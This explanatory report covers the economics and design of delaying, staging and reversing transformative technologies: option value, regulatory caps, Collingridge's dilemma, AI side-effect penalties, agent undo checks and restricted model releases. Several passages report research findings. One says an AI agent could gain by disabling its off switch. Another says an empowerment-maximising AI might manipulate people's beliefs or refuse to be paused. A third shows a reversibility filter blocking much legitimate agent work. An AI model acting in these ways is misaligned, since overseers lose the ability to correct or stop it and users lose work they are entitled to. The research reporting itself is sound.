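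A staged introduction might begin by giving the drug to a tenth of the people, who cannot stop taking it. This brings an average of 0.2 points in the first period. If the drug is safe, everyone takes it in the second period. If it is harmful, the original tenth go on losing 3 points, which lowers the average by 0.6. The total is 0.2 + 8 − 0.6, or 7.6. This is slightly worse than waiting if people would learn whether the drug is safe just by waiting, and far better if they could learn it only by using the drug. A country that was unsure should wait only if it was more than 93 per cent confident that waiting would be enough to find out.

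### Quasi-option value

Quasi-option value is the expected gain from keeping a choice open while information about it arrives. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced the term in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry developed the same idea that year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the idea using a tract of land that people can preserve or develop in each of two periods, but cannot restore once they develop it. An analyst who replaces the uncertain future benefits with their average, as Fisher admits he used to do, overlooks that people will know more when they choose again.

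The drug's second-period payoff, *B*, is either 10 or −30. Quasi-option value is the average payoff from choosing after learning *B*, E[max(0, *B*)], minus the best average payoff from choosing beforehand, max(0, E[*B*]). For the drug, that is 8 − 2, or 6. Quasi-option value is never negative, because people can always ignore the information. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so a country that cared only about averages would still want to find out before committing.

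Waiting can be the wrong choice even when quasi-option value is positive. Fisher and W. Michael Hanemann, in *Quasi-option value* (1987), traced one dispute in the field to confusion between this value and the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. If the drug had a 95 per cent chance of being safe, quasi-option value would still be 1.5 points, but adopting the drug at once would be worth 16 points and waiting only 9.5.

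Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the complete decision rule. He adds a "simple option value", which is what the chance to adopt later is worth if nobody learns anything in the meantime. Adopting now is right only if

net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value.

Adopting the drug immediately has a net present value of 4 points, and the simple option value is 2. Since 4 is less than 6 + 2, the country should wait.

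Economists define the term differently. The preferred definition in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, is the value of waiting minus the value of the best immediate commitment. For the drug, this gives 8 − 4 = 4 instead of 6. The advice is the same, but anyone who subtracted the OECD's figure from the 4 points of immediate adoption would wrongly conclude that the two policies were equally good.

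### How much a delay has to teach

Most delays would reveal some of the relevant information, but not all of it. If a harmful drug has a probability *q* of being detected during the moratorium, and the country adopts any drug not found to be harmful, waiting is worth 2 + 6*q*, which exceeds 4 when *q* is above one third. In general, with two periods, waiting is better when the expected harm it prevents is greater than the average benefit it gives up.

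People who agree about everything except the chance of harm can still reach opposite conclusions. If the truth is certain to emerge, waiting is better than adopting permanently only if the chance of harm is above about 14 per cent, so someone who puts it at 10 per cent should adopt immediately and someone who puts it at 20 per cent should wait.

A longer future makes waiting more attractive, because a mistake would last longer. If the drug would be in use for ten periods instead of two, adopting it immediately and permanently would bring 20 points. Waiting one period to learn the truth would bring 72, and even waiting seven would bring 24.

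But these totals combine gains and losses to different people, and later benefits cannot make up for a death during the delay. Relatedly, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that economists' usual advice to keep options open can fail when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period in return for more in another.

The few real estimates of what such delays are worth concern ordinary environmental decisions. The OECD describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty about the forests' value justified preserving more of them. But this uncertainty mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests were worth to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, by contrast, the chance to learn for another year before committing was worth over 75 per cent of what respondents would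 pay for the improvements. These results give little guidance on how large the effect would be for life extension or digital minds. But the Costa Rican result suggests that arguments about how good or bad an outcome would be may matter more than arguments about when people will find out.

### Why adoption might start slowly

A government can allow an option in some sectors and ban it in others. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may have a hidden flaw that causes a disaster at some unknown date. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The paper's example is schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

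In this model, society learns only by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that there will never be one, whether or not anyone is using the technology. A sector should switch when its immediate gain exceeds *μ* × *λ* × *η* × the loss from being stuck. Here *μ* is the current probability that the flaw exists, *λ* is the yearly rate at which an existing flaw leads to disaster, and *η* is the probability that the sector cannot switch back.

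In the paper's numerical illustration, *μ* starts at 20 per cent, *λ* is 5 per cent a year and *η* is one half. The gain from switching must therefore be at least 0.5 per cent of the loss from being stuck. After forty years without a disaster, *μ* falls to about 3 per cent, and the required gain falls to less than 0.1 per cent of that loss. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage switch first, followed by more dangerous ones. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe.

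Unexpectedly, full adoption should take longer if the new technology raises growth more. It should take about 40 years if the technology raises yearly growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 per cent.

Faster growth can favour waiting, partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. With future gains and losses discounted by 4 per cent a year, a harm of 1 unit in the first year that grows with the technology adds up to about 71 units at 2.6 per cent growth, but 500 at 3.8 per cent. A year's delay still loses only a year's gain, because most of the benefits lie far in the future and will still be available. In the early years, however, faster growth can favour earlier adoption because the new technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner.

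This is the most direct economic argument for treating fast progress as a reason for more caution, but it applies only in a limited range of cases. The model works only when growth stays below the discount rate, since otherwise the future benefits add up to infinity. An economy that doubled every year, as under Plan A, would grow far too fast for the model. The claim that a year's delay loses little also assumes that whoever misses this year's benefit can collect next year's, which is reasonable for a better factory but not for a dying patient. Acemoglu and Lensman also accept that faster adoption might be best if safeguards could prevent the misuse.

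Unregulated companies would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong sectors first, since disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A uniform tax would slow adoption everywhere without correcting this order. The paper instead suggests a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk sectors can use the technology freely and high-risk ones must wait until a set date. It proves that some version of this rule is better than no regulation, as long as companies in every sector bear less than the full damage.

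### Harms that only use reveals

The case for a general delay weakens if people learn about a technology's harms mainly by using it. Gans (2024) argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that a pause may then be the less cautious choice, because it postpones the discovery of harm. He contrasts this learning by doing with "lab learning", in which researchers can find the harm before anyone adopts the technology.

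In his model, the probability of noticing a harm equals the share of full adoption reached in the first period. Giving the drug to a tenth of people would therefore have only a 10 per cent chance of exposing a problem. If a share *x* of people take the drug in the first period and cannot stop, the total is 2 + 8*x* − 6*x*² points. A trial on a tenth of people is worth about 2.7 points, less than the 4 from giving it to everyone at once. The best policy is to give it to two-thirds of people immediately, which is worth about 4.7 points.

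The 7.6 points for a trial came from assuming that a small trial would reveal everything. That is plausible for liver damage, which a doctor can find in one patient, but much less so for effects that appear only when most people have taken the drug, such as employers expecting more work from everyone.

If people can stop taking the drug, Gans's assumption favours adopting it for everyone at once. In the example, a single period of use loses points on average once the chance of harm is above 25 per cent. Trying the drug for everyone is still worthwhile up to a 40 per cent chance, because the country can give it up if it proves harmful and keep it if it doesn't.

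Irreversibility changes the advice in opposite directions for optimists and pessimists. If the drug has a 20 per cent chance of causing harm, it looks good on average, but the possibility of learning more is a reason to give it to two-thirds of people at first instead of everyone. If the chance of harm is 28 per cent, someone who expected to learn nothing would reject the drug for good. But giving it to about two-fifths of people would be slightly better, because it might turn out to be safe.

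Lab learning works when lab conditions resemble real life, as they often do for drugs and building materials. Gans thinks it works much less well when a technology changes how people behave. For example, a social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but have wider effects once everyone uses it. In schools, generative AI might at first make students less motivated but later give them personal tutoring. A lab test that found only the early effect could delay a useful product.

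The social effects of life extension or emotional editing may appear only after wide use, which weakens the case for a moratorium. But wide use also makes a social change hard to undo, which weakens the case for speed, because Gans's strongest argument for speed applies to options that people can abandon. A society that had adapted its jobs, families and laws to an option for twenty years might not be able to abandon it, even if each person could stop using it.

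### A cap that moves with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for learning by doing and learning by waiting at the same time, and for later evidence that changes how earlier results should be interpreted. Suppose volunteers report feeling calmer after a year on a drug. If a study ten years later finds that they have stopped caring about their friends, the calm may have been an early symptom of that indifference.

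In this model, a company chooses how widely to use a technology in each period and can never scale back. The company may know more than the regulator, but it is also more willing to take risks because it cares less than society does about the harm or gains more from success. The regulator therefore sets an adaptive cap. In each period, the cap is the scale the regulator would choose, based on its own evidence, if it ran the technology itself. The company is free to choose its scale below the cap.

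They prove (Theorem 1) that no other policy gives society a better worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or exactly what it wants. If the company knows only what the regulator knows, the regulator cannot do better than choose the scale itself, so no policy can guarantee more than that. Society never does worse when the company knows more, because a company that stays below the cap must expect to lose by going further at that point. Society would suffer more of the harm and get less of the gain than the company would, so it benefits from the company's restraint too.

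Theorem 2 concerns whether the regulator would keep to its policy. If it had announced a ten-year ban and strong evidence of safety arrived after five, it would be tempted to end the ban early, and companies would plan on that. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the number of possible scales is finite, the adaptive cap is the only policy with the best worst-case result that the regulator would never have reason to replace. A reason to replace it would be another policy that does at least as well against every possible company and better against some. This favours moratoria that end when evidence arrives over those that end on a fixed date.

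A policy with a worst-case guarantee might still do much worse than another policy against the companies that actually exist. The proofs also assume that the regulator wants what is best for society, so they leave out officials' incentive to wait too long. A cap cannot make a company go faster, so it does not help when nobody wants to sell a useful drug.

The theorems give the form of a good limit but not its level. For the concentration drug, the cap in the first period should be zero if time alone will reveal the truth. It should be one-tenth if that is the smallest trial that will reveal it, and two-thirds if Gans is right that the chance of noticing harm rises in proportion to use. A regulator would need to know which of these is true to set the cap correctly.

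Past experience will not always show whether waiting would have been better. In their June 2026 paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments now seems premature because, in their view, more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling up had taught people a great deal. But adopting the concentration drug at once also turns out well four times in five, even though it is a worse choice than waiting to learn the truth. A good outcome is therefore only weak evidence that the gamble was sensible, though it is better evidence that people learned by doing.

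### Time to build safeguards

People can also use a delay to make an option safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model by letting a harmful technology become safe at some rate, as researchers find remedies or legislators pass laws. They assume that making the technology safe may get harder as it spreads, but never easier. An adaptive cap is still the best policy in the sense of both theorems, although the regulator must account for the safeguards when setting it.

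Suppose that during the wait chemists learn nothing about whether the concentration drug is harmful, but have a 50 per cent chance of removing any harm. The probability that the drug is safe rises from 0.8 to 0.9, so one period of use is then worth 9 − 3, or 6 points. Waiting is therefore better than adopting the drug immediately, which is worth 4 points, even though nobody has found out whether the original drug was harmful.

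However, this comparison assumes that the chemists can help only people who have not yet started taking the drug. If they could help existing users just as easily, the country could adopt the drug at once and get 2 points in the first period and 6 in the second, for a total of 8. A delay to build safeguards is therefore worthwhile only if they are harder to add after release. Laws might be harder to add later if a powerful new industry would oppose them. This is less likely to be a problem for treating a medicine's side effects, which doctors often learn to do while patients are taking it.

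Safeguards prepared in advance can also make waiting unnecessary, and Gans treats them as a form of insurance. If a treatment for personality damage reduced the possible loss from 30 points a period to 10, adopting the concentration drug at once would be worth 12 points, while waiting to learn whether it causes such damage would still be worth 8.

### Where the sums can mislead

All these calculations start with a known list of outcomes. Nobody has such a list for an option that could change what people are, and its worst effect may be one no researcher has thought to look for. The OECD chapter notes that delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the uncertainty. Waiting might still help by revealing possibilities nobody had imagined, but that benefit cannot be calculated beforehand.

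Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that no news is good news may also fail. The assumption is reasonable when a flaw would eventually cause a visible disaster. But if digital minds were suffering in ways that no one knew how to detect, ten years without complaints would be very little evidence about their welfare. Wider use would not reveal the suffering either, and people might take the lack of complaints as evidence of safety and build many more digital minds.

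People also have to judge the payoffs by the same values before and after they adopt the option. If the concentration drug makes people stop valuing the parts of their personality it removed, users may report a gain of 10 points where their earlier selves would have seen a loss of 30. A one-tenth trial would then make the drug appear safe in every case. The country would adopt it for everyone in the second period, and the trial would be worth 0.2 + 2, or 2.2 points, instead of 7.6. Even a moratorium doesn't keep values fixed, since people may get used to the idea of the drug.

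There is usually more than one regulator. This makes enforcement among rivals a problem, but it also lets countries learn from one another's experience, as Gans points out. If one country adopts the drug, its neighbours find out whether it is safe without taking the risk themselves. Each country would therefore prefer another to go first, so together they may run too few trials. An agreement to share the costs of a trial and compensate the volunteers could be more useful than an agreement to wait.

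Gans leaves the concentration of power, one of the gravest concerns about AI, out of his model. He doubts that laboratory tests or wider adoption would teach policymakers what they need to know about it, and he expects the answer to lie in changes to institutions. A trial might show that an automated police force makes few mistakes, but it would not show what a future ruler would do with one.

### What would settle the dispute

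The most useful medical evidence for deciding whether to delay an anti-ageing treatment would be a record of how researchers discovered the late harms of similar treatments. If they had found most of them through animal studies and early warning signs before wide use, a short moratorium would probably be justified. If doctors had usually found them only in large numbers of patients, regulators should favour a staged introduction. The choice would also depend on whether patients recovered after stopping treatment. Researchers would learn little from a moratorium about the social effects, such as rulers staying in power for centuries, because nobody would be living longer while it lasted. The case for delay on those grounds depends on whether legislators could pass term limits before release that they could not pass afterwards.

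To judge emotional editing, researchers need the opinions of people who have lived with an edit and then had it reversed. If most of them wanted the edit back, that would be much better evidence in its favour than the contentment of people who still had it. If many were relieved to lose it, regulators would have good reason to keep the trial small. If an edit can't be reversed, this evidence would never exist, and regulators would have to rely on family, friends and what the person had earlier said they valued.

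The crucial finding about digital minds would be a test for consciousness that researchers with different theories accepted. If researchers could develop one by studying a few systems, there would be a strong case for a moratorium on building millions until then. If neither time nor use would ever reveal which systems were conscious, building them at once would come out ahead in the example, by 4 points to 2. But that result assumes a 0.8 probability that they are harmless, and nobody yet has good grounds for choosing that number.

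## Whether new options can be undone

The concentration drug was worth adopting at once if people could later give it up, but a country that could never go back did better to wait for evidence. Under a reversibility requirement, regulators would have to tell these cases apart before anyone sells the drug, so they would need to know what might stop people from going back.

A new option may be physically impossible to undo. If a company releases a gene-edited insect that breeds in the wild, nobody can collect all its descendants. If someone publishes the recipe for a virus, deleting the page won't make readers forget it. Irreversibility can also be social, when people have the means to go back but have come to depend on the option. A hospital that no longer trains anyone to read scans without AI can't simply switch the AI off. In a third kind, irreversibility in the judge, the option changes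 the person who would decide whether to go back.

An option can be easy to undo in one of these ways and hard in another. For example, an implant that suppresses jealousy might have a working off switch that its owner never wants to use, and a regulator who tested only the switch would miss that problem.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British historian of science David Collingridge described the social obstacle in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his warning that by the time the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that the knowledge comes late because many effects appear only once a technology is in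 widely used products.

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but they couldn't have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time they understood these harms, so many other technologies had developed around the car that changing it meant changing them too, a problem Collingridge called entrenchment.

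Forecasts can help create the dependence. Planners who fear an electricity shortage build extra power stations, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the higher demand seems to prove the planners right. Collingridge called this the "hedging circle".

He didn't expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He advised people to prefer decisions where they can discover a mistake quickly and correct it, both at little expense. In practice this favours small units, low fixed costs and short lead times. The opposite cases he studied include nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. By the same reasoning, a daily pill against ageing would be better than a single permanent gene edit, and a school should rent an AI tutor by the term before it dismisses any teachers.

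Croy objects that ease of correction costs money, and that nobody can work out how much to spend on it while the harms are unknown. The car makers of 1908 could hardly have priced a system for monitoring air pollution. Counting the options a decision leaves open doesn't help either, since every decision closes some and opens others. People need to know how many good options remain, which requires some ability to predict. He would settle for making sure that at least some of the alternatives under development are easy to correct.

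Croy is right that a regulator can't use Collingridge's advice to set a budget. But a regulator doesn't need to foresee a particular harm to know that patients can stop taking a pill more easily than they can undo a gene edit. If the two work about equally well, that is reason enough to choose the pill. If the pill works half as well, the regulator still has to weigh the known loss of benefit against the unknown harm the edit might do.

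### When the option changes the judge

In his essay *Changing Emotions*, Yudkowsky warns, "Make the wrong shift, and you won't want to change back." His main example is a man who wants to spend a week as a woman, with a female brain as well as a female body. Memories are records of activity in particular brain circuits, so if those circuits were rewired, the woman he became might find his memories alien or even horrifying. Yudkowsky thinks she would need both the old and new circuits to make sense of her past, and no human brain has ever had both. She might also prefer to stay a woman when the week ended, and he asks why the man's earlier wish to return should bind her.

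One commenter, a trans woman, objected to his assumption that biology fixes gendered behaviour at birth. If she is right, this change would be less drastic than he supposed. It would still be unclear whose wish should count, just as it would be for someone who removed their own jealousy.

Some edits might also lead to further edits. Guilt restrains people partly because they can't switch it off, and R. Scott Bakker's short story "Crash Space" explores what happens if they can. Suppose a man turns down his concern for the future for one reckless evening. While it is low, he has less reason to restore it and more reason to lower it further. If he cut it by a tenth every evening, he would have about an eighth of it left after twenty evenings, though he never decided to lose it. Bakker uses the term "crash space" for a situation where people's usual ways of solving problems seem to apply but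 don't work.

People already manage their feelings to some extent, as when they sit still for the dentist's drill, and most of them don't spiral. But the brain limits how far they can go, and this technology would remove that limit. Nobody has had that much control yet, so the spiral is only a plausible guess.

The values people use to judge a technology can change without any edit to their brains. In *Ethics from Within* (2019), Kudina and Verbeek studied online discussions of Google Glass, spectacles with a built-in camera and display, and found that people worked out new meanings of privacy as they discussed the device. If a technology helps shape the values people use to assess it, a society that is content with it after twenty years may have learned that it was harmless, or may have stopped minding the harm.

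### Counting what an action closes off

AI researchers have tried to define reversibility precisely enough for a machine to calculate it. They started with the problem of a robot breaking a vase as it crosses a room because nobody told it that vases matter. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed penalising the robot for reducing the number of states it could still reach. A state is one complete way the robot's world could be, and the robot can reach it if some series of actions leads to it.

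The penalty compares the present with a baseline, such as the world as it would be if the robot had done nothing. Write *R*(*x*; *s*) for the reachability of state *s* from state *x*, which in the simplest version is 1 if the robot can get there for certain and 0 if it can't get there at all. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all the states:

penalty = (1/number of states) × the sum over *s* of max(*R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(now; *s*), 0).

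Suppose a robot manages a piece of land that has five possible states. The robot can clear the old forest there or protect it in a way that nobody can cancel.

| State of the land | Do nothing | Clear the forest | Protect it for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old forest | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Old forest with footpaths | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Farm | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Houses | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Car park | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty | 0 | 2/5 | 3/5 |

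Clearing the forest makes two of the five states unreachable, so the penalty is 2/5. Permanent protection makes three unreachable and gets a higher penalty, 3/5, although most people would probably miss an ancient forest more than a car park. The penalty also depends on how finely the designer divides the world into states. If the designer lists ten layouts of car park separately, there are fourteen states, and the penalty for clearing the forest falls to 2/14.

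Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states much more than others, and suggest giving each state a weight. If the two forest states had weights of 0.4 each and the other three shared the remaining 0.2, clearing would score 0.8 and protection 0.2. But somebody must choose the weights, and people disagree about what they should be for transformative options.

Relative reachability improves on a yes-or-no test of reversibility. In one simulation, a robot had to push a box out of its way, and no push would let it return everything to its starting position. A yes-or-no test gave every push the maximum penalty, so the robot took the shortest path and jammed the box in a corner. With relative reachability, the robot pushed the box to the side, where it could still move the box. A law requiring reversibility could make the same mistake if it treated all irreversible effects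 alike. It would also forbid useful acts that can't be undone, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. The researchers subtract the penalty from the robot's reward, so a large enough benefit can justify an irreversible step.

The choice of baseline also matters. In another simulation, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Robots that used the starting state as their baseline took the sushi off the belt, because eating it would count as an irreversible loss. An authority that tried to preserve the world as it was in a particular year would have a similar reason to interfere with changes unrelated to the option it was regulating.

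*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a related method, attainable utility preservation, which considers goals instead of states. The designer gives the robot a list of extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them. For each goal, the robot compares the best total score it could expect after the action with the best it could expect after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of these differences, divided by the total for doing nothing and multiplied by a number λ that sets how cautious the robot should be.

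Suppose the penalty is based on three goals for the same land: growing food, housing people and walking in an old forest. The robot could score 10 on each if it left the land alone, and clearing the forest would reduce only the forest score to zero. The penalty would then be λ × 10/30, or about 0.22 with a λ of 0.67, the setting Turner and colleagues mostly used. If the forest walk were missing from the list, the penalty would be zero.

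Turner and colleagues chose the extra goals at random, and in one test five of them were enough to prevent the damage. They attribute this to many goals depending on the same things, so that protecting a few tends to protect others. They also penalise gains in ability, because a robot that disabled its off switch would be better able to pursue almost any goal. The simplest version of their method still failed a test of this penalty, because the benefit of disabling the switch came one step after the method checked for a gain in ability.

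These experiments used tiny worlds on a grid. Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact calculation is impractical in anything more complex.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) points out that a state may also stay reachable even though the people concerned cannot reach it themselves. For example, a town might be able to get rid of its automated police only if the company running them agreed. A measure of reachability would show no loss, even though the residents had lost control. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) therefore measures how well people can attain a wide variety of goals, which is closer to what supporters of a reversibility requirement want. However, according to the paper's own analysis, an AI trying to increase this measure might manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to let them pause it.

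### Undo for working agents

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents that send messages, change files and make bookings. Before an agent takes an action, a program looks for a way to reverse it. The program scores the action from 0 to 1 and blocks it if the score is below 0.8. If undoing the action takes several steps, the worst step determines the score. A person sets the underlying values in advance, including the deduction for something like a cancellation fee.

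In one study, six AI models did simulated work for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Blocking hard-to-reverse actions raised the average score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. One small model improved from 0.29 to 0.47 on airline tasks, but a stronger one fell from about 0.46 to 0.21 on retail tasks. The scores measure how well the models did their tasks. They show that a strict rule can block a lot of useful work, but they don't measure how much harm it prevents.

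In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have a complete record of that state, the person responsible must be able to restore it alone, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. All three would be hard to meet with emotional editing. Nobody can record a whole brain, the patient would depend on a clinic that might close, and her family would have reacted to the new personality from the first day.

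Few transformative options could be undone without leaving some lasting difference, so a workable requirement would have to allow for some. Waghmare and Sufi have a separate class for actions that leave a limited difference the person responsible accepts. When the action is an edit to someone's emotions, the person who decides whether to accept the difference may be the one whose standards the edit changed.

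Their experiments also show how undoing a change can do damage. After an agent edited a file and a colleague added work of their own, the researchers restored the saved original, which erased both the agent's edit and the colleague's work. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in separate paragraphs, but it left overlapping changes for someone to sort out. Similarly, if a woman restored her jealousy after ten years, she and her partner might by then have built their marriage on its absence.

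An AI agent's own beliefs are easier to reset than its effects on the world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that an operator can always delete the later part of the text an agent is working from. The makers of a digital mind might be able to reset it in a similar way if they kept an old copy. But restoring a ten-year-old copy would erase ten years of the mind's life, which might seriously wrong it.

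Even for software, people may find it hard to apply a definition consistently. Sufi reviewed the project's draft ratings for a sample of tools that agents use, mostly by approving ratings an AI had suggested. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 placed the tool in a less reversible class. Sufi was a co-author and the AI made some errors, so these figures don't show how often independent experts would disagree. Some differences came from questions any regulator would face, such as whether to count what outsiders might have seen and who can carry out the recovery.

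### Refusing can be irreversible too

Both grid-world measures can give a penalty of zero for doing nothing. That is convenient for designing robots, but it hides a serious objection to any reversibility requirement, which is that delay can also do irreversible harm. People grow old and die while a treatment is off the market, and approving it later can't give them those years back. Collingridge himself called time a "powerful closer of options", and Croy argues that a less flexible approach can be reasonable when the need is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS.

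Krakovna and colleagues describe a version of the problem in which a robot is driving along a winding road. If the robot does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee in the car seems harmless when compared with doing nothing. They suggest comparing the robot's actions with following the road instead, but admit that this kind of baseline is hard to define for tasks in general. It is even harder to define for ageing, where people disagree about whether growing old is the normal course to follow or a harm to prevent.

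Supporters of the requirement can reply that refusal is irreversible for individuals but not for society. A country that refuses a treatment this year can approve it next year, but a country that releases a self-spreading organism decides for everyone who comes later. This reply is strong when a mistake could affect all future generations, but weak for a medicine whose harms fall on patients who can stop taking it.

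The reply also assumes that people will be able to end the refusal. Research teams may break up, companies may grow rich selling alternatives, and people may come to prefer the ban, as Hanson fears they would come to prefer a long reflection. Refusal can therefore become hard to reverse both because society has adapted to it and because the preferences of the people judging it have changed. The deaths of people who die during the refusal are also physically irreversible. A fair requirement would take into account what release and refusal would each make impossible, for whom, and how bad the losses would be. Severity matters because, as Waghmare and Sufi note, even an action that people can later make up for may do serious harm first.

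### Devices for going back

An expiry date ends permission for an option unless a regulator renews it, so the option's supporters have to make the case for continuing. The first date needs to come before people depend on the option, or the regulator will feel obliged to renew. The best evidence that expiry dates work would be cases where regulators let permission lapse after bad results, and use of the option then fell. The dates would be a formality if regulators renewed every permission whatever the results.

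Changes to the mind could reverse automatically at the end of a trial period. An emotional edit might wear off after a month, and the person could have it again only by asking once she was back to her usual self. With the Windows-style timer described earlier, she would have decided whether to keep the edit while still under its influence. A compulsory week between asking for a change and getting it would also help against the spiral, because the man on his reckless evening would have time to cancel.

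Researchers could test whether people return to how they were before by giving some volunteers the edit and others a placebo. Once the edit had worn off, friends who didn't know who had received it would describe each volunteer's personality. If the two groups' descriptions differed no more than they had before the trial, that would be good evidence that people return after a month with the edit. It would be much weaker evidence about someone who had lived with the edit for ten years and arranged her life around it.

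Keeping the old system running is the most direct protection against dependence on the new one. A hospital could go on training some doctors to read scans unaided, and a school could keep teachers who can run a class without an AI tutor. This costs money every year, and the old system may never be needed, so managers will be tempted to let it decay. They can check that it still works by using it. When Waghmare and Sufi carried out undo procedures and compared the results with the saved originals, they found one situation in which the documented way of reversing a change failed to restore everything.

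A hospital could do the same by switching off its AI for a day each year without warning, with staff ready to restore it if patients were in danger. It would record how many scans the doctors read, how many they got wrong and how long the work took to recover. If the doctors coped easily in the first year and badly in the fifth, the hospital would know it was becoming dependent while it still had people who could train others. It wouldn't have to predict what might be wrong with the AI, which Collingridge thought people would learn too late.

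## Whether staged introduction buys enough time

Once every ward uses AI, a hospital that switches it off for a day might discover that it can no longer manage without it. Staged introduction is meant to reveal such problems while few people have the new option. Whether it does depends on how long the harm takes to appear and how soon somebody else offers the same option to everyone.

### What drug trials find and miss

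Medicine has the most developed system of stages. In the United States a new drug usually goes through these phases:

| Phase | Usual size | What researchers look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 volunteers | Safe doses and common side effects |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Signs that the drug works, and more side effects |
| 3 | 300–3,000 patients | Whether it does better than a placebo or an existing treatment |
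| 4 | Patients taking it after approval | Rarer and slower harms |

Before a drug trial, researchers write down what they will measure and what would count as success. The company that hopes to sell the drug needs an ethics committee's approval for each trial and a regulator's approval to put the drug on sale, and an independent board can often stop a trial early. If a trial goes badly, doctors stop giving the drug and keep watching the volunteers. The regulator can also withdraw the drug after approving it.

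Even a large trial can easily miss a rare harm. If a drug injures one person in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has a 74 per cent chance of producing no injuries. Researchers would need about 30,000 people for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

Adding volunteers to a trial doesn't make slow harms appear sooner. For about thirty years, American doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone called diethylstilbestrol. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters, who were by then in their teens and twenties.

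Other effects depend on how many people use a technology, so even a one-tenth trial of the concentration drug might miss them. A trial can show that an antibiotic cures the patients who take it, but not how fast bacteria will become resistant once millions take it. For emotional editing, a regulator could detect some of these effects by offering the edit to every adult in one town, instead of to the same number of people scattered across a country. Researchers could then see whether employers started to expect it.

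### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a program that wrote passable paragraphs, in stages. It feared that people would use the program to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full version in November. Between releases, outside researchers tested how convincing readers found the text, and OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full version's output. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. But two computer scientists from Brown University published their own replica of the full version in August, so OpenAI withheld very little by waiting until November. It also couldn't have withdrawn a version once it was published, because anyone could keep a copy.

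Developers now run most of their best models on computers they control, so they can cut off access. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google restricted models that were very good at finding flaws in software, an ability that helps defenders repair systems and attackers break into them.

Anthropic went first, announcing on 7 April that it would give Claude Mythos Preview to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, all for defensive work. It promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). In June it added about 150 organisations, each of which first had to meet security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

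Anthropic never planned to release Mythos Preview to everyone. It later developed Claude Fable for the general public, with safeguards that block or limit the model's work in risky areas. Vetted organisations can still apply for access to the full abilities of newer Mythos models, and on 6 October Anthropic divided that access into three tiers. By then, the restriction had lasted six months and had no end date.

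The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, under export controls. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company later restored access for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. A developer that hosts its model can therefore reverse a stage of a release, although users keep what they have already learned about other people's software.

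On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it would soon make GPT-6 Astra available, but would limit the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Approved defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue, but OpenAI gave no date. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them. OpenAI said it would widen access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". It also says that security firms that use its restricted models on behalf of customers may have to meet conditions such as identity checks, agreed limits on what they may test, logging and human oversight.

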